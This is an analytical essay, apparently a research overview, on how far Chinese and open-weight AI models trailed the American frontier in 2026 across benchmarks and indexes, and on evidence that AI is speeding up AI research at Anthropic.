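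The figures for open-weight models also depend on such rules. In October 2025, Epoch AI put their average lag since January 2023 at three months in its headline and 3.5 months in its notes, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was seven points, with an interval from zero to 14. At times there was no gap. In mid-2024, Llama 3.1-405B was about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

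Epoch AI's figures for January to May 2026 are a lag of four months and a gap of eight points (with an interval of 7 to 11). Both are well inside the October intervals, so the change from three months to four is poor evidence of a growing lead. The earlier figures also cover nearly three years, while the later ones cover only five months.

Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and open-weight models by about three, even though most leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because Meta, an American company, had the best open-weight models for much of 2023 and 2024. The two comparisons also use different rules for deciding when a model has caught up. The comparison of countries uses the one-point rule. For open-weight models in 2026, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat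 the closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule makes it easier to catch up, because a model can be a few points behind and still win one recalculation in 20. As a result, the lag for open-weight models is four months instead of six.

### The government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. But in DeepSeek's own report, on benchmarks the company had chosen, V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

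CAISI also uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, but in a simpler form than the ECI. If model *i* has capability *θ*ᵢ and task *j* has difficulty *δ*ⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)))

CAISI's formula has one parameter for each task, its difficulty, and no slope. CAISI applies it to individual tasks, whereas Epoch AI applies its own formula to scores on whole benchmarks. CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It weighted the domains equally, and also the benchmarks within each domain. To compare V4 with older models, CAISI fitted the formula to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

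| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
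| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall score | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

V4 is within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and 33 to 39 points behind on the other three. An average of the nine percentages would hide this split.

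GPT-5.5's overall score is 460 points higher than V4's. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by about three, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12 times V4's. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance, and if V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about a 58% chance. The ratio of odds calculated from scores on a whole benchmark is smaller (about 4.5 on PortBench), partly because each benchmark includes some tasks that are easy for both models and some that are too hard for both.

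Arena's ratings convert points to odds in almost the same way, so the contrast with the AI Index's near-parity is striking. A 39-point lead in Arena's votes gives odds of about 1.25 to 1. The two figures involve different models, but the kind of test probably matters more, since everyday questions are rarely as hard as exploiting a software flaw.

CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's of four also differ less than they appear to. CAISI found V4 similar to GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the leading model. Epoch AI likewise compares its average gap of eight points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The two organisations therefore roughly agree on how far behind the best open-weight models were in capability, but differ more on how to convert that gap into months. CAISI also found that the American trend had led the Chinese one by roughly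 eight months, so V4 had neither caught up nor fallen further behind.

### Reasons to doubt the result, and replies

Outsiders cannot check PortBench because CAISI, which built it, keeps the tasks secret and had not published a full description when it released the results. CAISI may also have an interest in the result, since it is part of the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls on chips. It is less clear which result would suit CAISI, because a large gap would suggest that the controls are working and a small one would help those who want to tighten them.

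CAISI denies choosing its benchmarks by their results and says it committed to the set in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. The strongest support comes from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark from the independent ARC Prize Foundation. V4 scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 on that benchmark and 34 points below it on PortBench, CAISI's secret test, so there is evidence of a large gap even without PortBench.

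CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance, but it already knew where Chinese models tended to be weak, so its choice of benchmarks could still affect the measured gap. In November 2025 it had tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5. Kimi was slightly ahead on the SMT mathematics problems, with 93.1% against 91.8%, but on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%. A suite that gives two-fifths of its weight to cybersecurity and software will therefore show a larger gap than one made up mostly of knowledge and mathematics. CAISI has good reasons to care about those two domains, but the eight-month lag is an average for its chosen mix of tasks.

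CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where the two could be compared.

### Public and held-out tests

A held-out benchmark's questions are not public. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are both held-out, although a few outside companies may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions. A developer can do well on a public benchmark because the model's training data included the questions and answers, or because the developer kept adjusting the model until its score rose. Neither can easily happen when the developer has never seen the questions.

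The best comparison in CAISI's results is between two software benchmarks. V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 34 points behind on PortBench, which is private. Scores on SWE-bench still had room to rise, so a ceiling cannot explain the small gap there. But the tasks differ, and V4 may be worse at rewriting a whole program than at fixing one fault. Secrecy cannot be the only reason for the large gaps, because V4 trailed GPT-5.5 the most on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

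In a comparison across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones by about the middle of 2026. For each benchmark, the lag is the time between when a closed model first passes a given score and when an open-weight model passes the same score, usually measured at every 5 percentage points. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

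Several things may exaggerate the lag on private tests. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies so that the questions do not reach the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. CAISI avoids this problem by downloading the models and running them on servers it controls. Some private tests are also not equally private for all developers. OpenAI, for example, has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. The growth of the lag since January 2025 also starts from an unusually low point, when DeepSeek had just copied a new and still cheap method, so some of that growth would have happened even if leaders gained nothing from being ahead.

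### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers a model that Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it a month later. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as good as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of a little over four months.

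Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On CAISI's held-out test it was far below that.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held-out) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) | 39.3% | 32% | 48.4% | 70.5% |

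Some of the fall from eight months to six probably reflects progress by Chinese developers, since GLM-5.2 did better than V4 at hacking. But GLM-5.2 was no better than V4 on PortBench, and the tests had changed. The 15 benchmarks behind CAISI's July estimate no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had been 33 points behind. In May, ARC-AGI-2 had been the only benchmark in the abstract reasoning domain, which carried a fifth of the weight. Without it, V4's lag might have been less than eight months. CAISI did not publish an estimate for V4 without ARC-AGI-2, so it is impossible to know how much of the change came from the models.

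CAISI's July results also include Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview, which scored only two points higher than GPT-5.5 on PortBench. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The best released model is therefore close to the true frontier in some kinds of work but well behind it in others.

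### The same gap on different scales

The gap between two models can shrink on one scale while growing on another. To illustrate with the ECI formula, suppose a follower always stays eight ECI points behind the leader as both improve, and both repeatedly take ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21.

| Leader's ECI | Follower's ECI | Leader's score | Follower's score | Difference (points) | Follower's failures per leader's failure |
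|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 136 | 42.7% | 12.2% | 30.5 | 1.5 |
| 152 | 144 | 80.0% | 42.7% | 37.3 | 2.9 |
| 160 | 152 | 95.5% | 80.0% | 15.5 | 4.5 |
| 168 | 160 | 99.1% | 95.5% | 3.6 | 5.2 |

In each row, the follower has reached the leader's level from the row before, so the lag in months stays constant if the frontier moves at a steady pace. The difference in scores first grows and then almost disappears, which a newspaper could report as China catching up. But the follower also goes from failing one and a half times as often as the leader to failing five times as often, which could equally be reported as China falling behind.

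This happens when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. The mathematics rows in CAISI's table for V4 look like the last row here. The difference between 96% and 99% is weak evidence of which model is better at harder mathematics, and a few faulty questions could account for it.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, by Fogelson and colleagues, proves that gaps eventually vanish on any scale with a maximum. The proof holds even if the developers' budgets grow at different rates. Suppose the leader and the follower start with the same effective compute, and the leader's grows a hundredfold every year while the follower's grows tenfold. The leader has a thousand times as much after three years and a million times as much after six. On a scale that adds a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute, as the ECI seems to do, the gap doubles between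 year three and year six.

For scales with no maximum, Fogelson and colleagues find that, under a mild condition on how smoothly scores grow, the gap vanishes only if the score rises more slowly than log(log *C*), where *C* is effective compute. This function itself grows very slowly. In the example, the leader's log *C* is always twice the follower's, so their values of log(log *C*) always differ by log 2. Almost any open-ended scale in practical use will therefore show a lasting gap between developers whose compute grows at different rates. A widening gap on the ECI could then come entirely from the leader's faster-growing budget, even if better AI had not sped up its research.

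The proof concerns the very long run, and Fogelson and colleagues note that even a gap which must eventually close usually widens first. They illustrate this with the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In their example, a leader and a low-budget follower both start from GPT-4, and the follower improves more slowly. The gap between their time horizons keeps growing, but the gap between their success rates on tasks of a fixed length, such as one hour, grows for a while and then shrinks as the follower also becomes reliable at them.

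When it launched the ECI, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gap of eight points means that the leader's model can handle tasks about three times as long as the follower's can. If the leader's time horizon is one hour, the follower's is about 20 minutes, a difference of 40 minutes. After both have doubled five times, the horizons are 32 hours and nearly 11 hours, a difference of about 21 hours, although the gap is still eight ECI points.

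Fogelson and colleagues warn that the gap between the United States and China could grow on one measure and shrink on a closely related one, and that choosing between the measures means deciding how valuable extra capability is. For someone who wants answers to competition mathematics problems, V4 was already about as useful as GPT-5.5. The difference between 11 and 32 hours would matter much more to a developer that wants AI to carry out multi-day research projects.

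## Kimi K3 and the spread among developers in the second half of 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which seemed to be weeks behind the frontier on some tests and half a year behind on others. The model, announced on 16 July, was by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. It came third on Artificial Analysis's index, after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

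Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 counted how often K3 did better than three recent American models.

| American model | Days before K3 | Benchmarks on which K3 did better (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 19 |

(These dates put Fable 5's launch on 9 June, three weeks earlier than the date a Moonshot employee gave when answering the claim that K3 was distilled from it.)

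Of the 35 benchmarks, 12 tested vision, 12 tested work as an agent, 8 tested coding, and 3 tested knowledge and reasoning. Moonshot included no tests of hacking or of handling long documents, and scaling01 also found no serious test of mathematics. A count of wins also doesn't reflect their size, since a lead of half a point counts as much as a lead of 20 points.

### A large gap in one skill

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested one of the missing skills. They used ExploitBench and a simulated attack on a company's network, with the American models' safeguards switched off (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

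| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks completed to the highest level (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the simulated attack (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 finished the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best released American models finished it in six or seven. The testers called the results preliminary, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking skill on ExploitBench alone. But the 44-point gap is much too large to be explained by the test set-up, since GLM-5.2's score in this evaluation differs by only three points from its score in CAISI's separate report that month.

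The hacking scores show that K3 could not do everything the leading models could, but they don't prove that it was worse overall, because a model can make up for a weakness in one skill with strengths in others. K3 led a leaderboard for building web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, which is useful in AI research.

K3 was weak at advanced mathematics as well as hacking. In Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The two skills are quite different, and Moonshot had published results for neither, so the 35 benchmarks it did publish probably made K3 look stronger than it was.

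### Six weeks or five months

Estimates of K3's lag also depend on the index used. scaling01 took the American models that scored just above and just below K3 on each index and counted the days since each came out. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which put the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, it fell between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months.

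The ECI figure is provisional because it uses a score of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) that scaling01 calculated from the benchmark results available in the first days. Most of the difference between the two lags probably comes from what the scales measure. Agent work and short coding tasks make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and K3 did well on both. The ECI gives more weight to hard tests that separate the best models.

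If trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, where they were improving faster, but would never overtake them on the ECI. A ceiling effect may explain part of the Chinese models' faster improvement on Artificial Analysis's index, although they still improved faster after scaling01 adjusted for the index's maximum of 100.

Comparing test scores alone also leaves out the models' size and how much text they use to reason. The chief executive of the coding company Cursor has suggested that Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT models had about 1.5 trillion parameters, probably referring to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. If so, Moonshot matched Opus 4.8 on many tests with a model nearly twice as large. K3's reasoning also used more text than American models did to reach an answer.

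### The lag by December

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with further training, so Moonshot made the improvement in 14 weeks without starting from scratch. Raschka measured the model's lag on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time, unlike the company's better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change from one version to the next.

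Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when customers could first use it, 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The model did not change during those six weeks. The 52-day figure is the most relevant for comparing developers, because publishing the weights did not make Moonshot more capable.

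By Raschka's count, the lag when the weights were published was 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026. Among the Chinese models, the lag fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, which suggests a shrinking gap. But three releases by two companies are a small sample, and Raschka included only major models.

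The score gap widened during the autumn. In October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. By 4 December it was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models in November, and changes to the index may also explain some of the increase.

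Followers were further behind in hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

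The American models in that comparison all predate April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI has seen. The institute warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. K3 had not matched them in July. On 16 October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier, near the top of UK AISI's range. The gap's narrowing since 2025 may therefore have stopped, but the two organisations use different tests, so their figures together do not reliably show a trend.

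Other estimates from these months cover different things. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a four-month lag, based on a figure from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a longer lag of six to 18 months and blamed a shortage of computing power, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.

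| Published in 2026 | Source | What was compared with the American or closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI (provisional) | 4.4–5.3 months |
| July | UK AISI | Open-weight models in hacking | 4–7 months |
| July | Li | Chinese AI in general (Liang's estimate) | 6–18 months |
| September | Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models (Mozilla's estimate) | 4 months |
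| September | Epoch AI | Open-weight models in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | Open-weight models in hacking | 6–7 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 3 months |
| December | Raschka | Amazon's Ergo on the Progress Index | 6 months |

The shortest lags come from Artificial Analysis's two indexes, and the longer ones come mostly from specialised tests that developers have less reason to prepare for. Almost every row of the table uses a different test, so the table does not form a time series.

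The state newspaper China Daily reported in October 2026 that the gap had fallen to about 3%, "the lowest on record" (*China narrowing AI gap with US*). If the figure refers to Arena ratings, it was not the lowest, since Stanford HAI had reported a gap of 1.7% for February 2025.

### The forecast of nine months

In late November several news outlets reported that the Chinese lag could soon grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that it could reach up to nine months because of export controls, Chinese chip technology that is still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported a matching internal estimate from October, in which DeepSeek's researchers said a lag of three to six months could become nine if they lost all access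 to distillation. The nine-month estimate therefore assumed a complete loss of access, which had not yet happened.

There were already some signs of delay. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but released the much smaller GLM-5.4 instead. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation.

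Since 19 November, a new American rule has required Chinese companies to get a licence to use large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s. The News International reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

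Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If a developer is always two months behind on release day and releases a model every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight by the next release and averages five. With a year between releases, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Other Chinese developers might fill the gaps between one company's releases, but the new rule affects them too.

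If the lag does reach nine months for these reasons, it will show that followers depended on American models and chips, but not that being ahead had begun to speed up the leaders' progress. In the gap equation, diffusion would have slowed, but the leaders' feedback could be unchanged.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a similar argument in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. They want to know how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down, which can't be inferred from the present lag because the American-derived part would presumably slow down as well.

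### The spread inside the United States

National comparisons hide large differences between American companies. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, yet its model Ergo was almost three months further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro, which was made by a Chinese start-up with restricted access to chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic stayed close to each other throughout the period. In July scaling01 found that they had followed almost the same path on Artificial Analysis's index. Google had by then fallen behind the best Chinese models, and its trend did not look promising. But by October it had caught up with OpenAI on that index, according to Willison, and in November it was first on Arena.

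Meta's recovery on Arena between March and November is harder to confirm elsewhere. Franzen reported in October that K3.1 Pro had overtaken Meta's new model, Muse Wonder, on Artificial Analysis's index. K3.1 Pro had also overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so its lead over Muse Wonder is weak evidence of how Meta compared with OpenAI.

xAI had the second-best model on Arena in March 2026, eight points behind Anthropic's. In November it had none in the top ten. OpenAI had none there either, despite its second place on Artificial Analysis's index, so the Arena result is only weak evidence that xAI had become less capable. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3.1 Pro's second place in October means that all of xAI's models scored below it.

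The phrase "many developers converge" fit 2024, when five companies matched GPT-4 within about five months, but it was misleading by late 2026. By then three American developers were trading first place, Moonshot and Meta sometimes came close to them, and several other well-funded companies were months behind.

If AI leads compound, companies that fall behind should find it increasingly hard to return to the frontier. Google and Meta both returned within months, which is evidence against strong compounding among released models. But both companies can pay for a recovery with advertising profits. A start-up that fell equally far behind might lose its investors before it could recover.

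Estimates that one developer is pulling ahead have also been fragile. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, compared with 16.2 for Z.ai, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. Leaving out one model, Mythos Preview, reduced Anthropic's rate to 18.1. At 25 points a year, Anthropic would have risen from about 161 in April to 171 by the beginning of September. Its Fable 5.1, released then, scored 164, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 soon afterwards.

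### Models that developers have not released

Developers can use their best models internally before outsiders can test them, so the public lag differs from the true one:

true lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If the public lag is 93 days, and the leader waits 42 days to release a finished model while the follower waits 10, the true lag is 125 days. Followers' delays are mostly unknown, but scaling01 thinks American developers test for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add about a month to the gap.

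Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's employees could use it from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it 42 days later, on 7 April, but made it available only to selected organisations. The general public got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, 105 days after employees got access to Mythos Preview. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, and Fable 5 scores 160. Anthropic may have improved Mythos Preview between February and April, in which case the delay for the finished version was shorter.

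OpenAI's o3 is an earlier example. OpenAI previewed it on 20 December 2024 and invited safety researchers to apply for early access, then released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek released R1 between those dates, when the public could compare it only with o1. Here too, the released version may have been better than the one OpenAI had in December.

Withholding a model affects the score gap and the lag differently. In late February 2026, the best public model scored about 155 on the ECI. If Mythos Preview was already at 161, the public frontier was about six points below the actual one, or about five months of progress at the usual pace, and any follower's measured score gap was too small by the same amount.

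K3's lag, by contrast, would hardly change, because it depends on when an American model first passed K3's score of 155.5. The first released model to do so was GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, 133 days before K3. If Mythos Preview is counted from 24 February, the day employees could use it, the lag becomes 142 days. The true figure is probably higher, since GPT-5.4 Pro must also have existed inside OpenAI before its release. The lag does not reflect how far a secret model is above the follower's level until the follower reaches that model's level.

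A constant release delay does little to distort the evidence on compounding. If leaders always release their models three months late and followers release theirs immediately, every public lag is three months too short, but the trend is correct. A growing delay is more serious because it can hide a widening lead. If followers still released immediately, but the leaders' delay grew from one month to three while the public lag stayed at four, the true lag would grow from five months to seven. The two cases of o3 and Mythos Preview are too few, and too different, to show whether delays are growing.

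In July, scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so strong partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back better models while release rules were uncertain, and presumed that GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 had already finished training. Fable 5.1 came out 47 days after K3, and Moonshot matched it on the Progress Index 52 days later.

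## Whether automated AI research is showing in the gaps

Rival models caught up with GPT-4 in 2024, and DeepSeek matched o1 in January 2025. Those events are evidence about automated AI research only if AI was already doing a useful share of the research. AI takes over research in stages, each with its own start date. In the coding stage, AI writes programs that people have asked for. In the experiment stage, it also runs experiments and helps choose them. In the replacement stage, developers no longer need human researchers.

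Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say the replacement stage begins when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026 they forecast that this would probably happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. All the measurements so far therefore concern coding and experiments.

### Coding and experiments

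Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which date the coding stage fairly well. Before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code Anthropic added to its own systems. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2024 level.

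Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code corresponds to much less than eight times as much research. Suppose an engineer spends half the day coding and half planning and reviewing, and every project needs both in the same proportion. Even if AI makes the coding instantaneous, the engineer can finish only twice as many projects. Kwa, a researcher at METR, analysed the figure with models of this kind, in which other work limits how much faster coding can help. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers are also producing code they would not previously have thought worth writing. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

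Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher than the evidence supports. In March 2026 the median estimate from 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty people have in judging such effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an influential 2025 study in which AI tools made software engineers less productive. The benefit of coding help was therefore still in doubt when DeepSeek released R1.

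The experiment stage started later. The table sets some of its measurements beside those for coding.

| Measure | Stage | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of new code at Anthropic | Coding | A few per cent (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | Coding | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of a small training program | Experiment | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
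| Claude's next step judged better than the researcher's | Experiment | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

In the third test, Claude rewrites a program that trains a small model, times it, and tries again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. The goal is fixed in advance, so the test measures how well Claude runs experiments but not whether it can think of good ones. The size of the speedup also depends on how inefficient the original program was.

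The last row comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Because Anthropic picked moments when researchers had made mistakes, the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

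A later outside comparison, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), found a stronger result. It tested models and human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so only the choice of experiments and the conclusions differed. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was smooth, the best model matched the best expert about three and a half months before Opus 5.5, or around the middle of 2026.

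Companies have also begun to spend far more on this kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Other developers therefore caught up with GPT-4 and replicated o1 before automation had got far even in coding. When scores were close in late 2025, AI was writing a growing amount of code but choosing few experiments. Only the gaps of 2026 can provide much evidence about AI that helps to direct research.

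### How much faster Anthropic is improving

None of these measures shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR sent a small team to Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It then used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to compare the growth in the company's scores since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

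Scores grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but thought that other causes had helped start it in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

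Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. The calculation is roughly 1 plus 80% of the 0.9 increase in the overall pace, which had risen to 1.9 times the old one. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which by the same calculation would put the AI-driven speed-up between 1.2 and 2.6 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland's group had given less than a 4% chance of an effect as large as 1.7 times by November.

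Speeding up progress 1.7 times also takes more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research needs chips for experiments as well as people, and the supply of chips does not grow when people work faster. So even if Anthropic's staff were right that their personal output had risen fourfold, the pace of progress could have less than doubled.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason implies that Anthropic thinks its rivals could use what it knows.

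The timing of AI's effect on research is somewhat clearer than its size. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has also passed its higher threshold, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI as a plausible cause. AI therefore probably began to have a substantial effect in the spring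 or summer of 2026.

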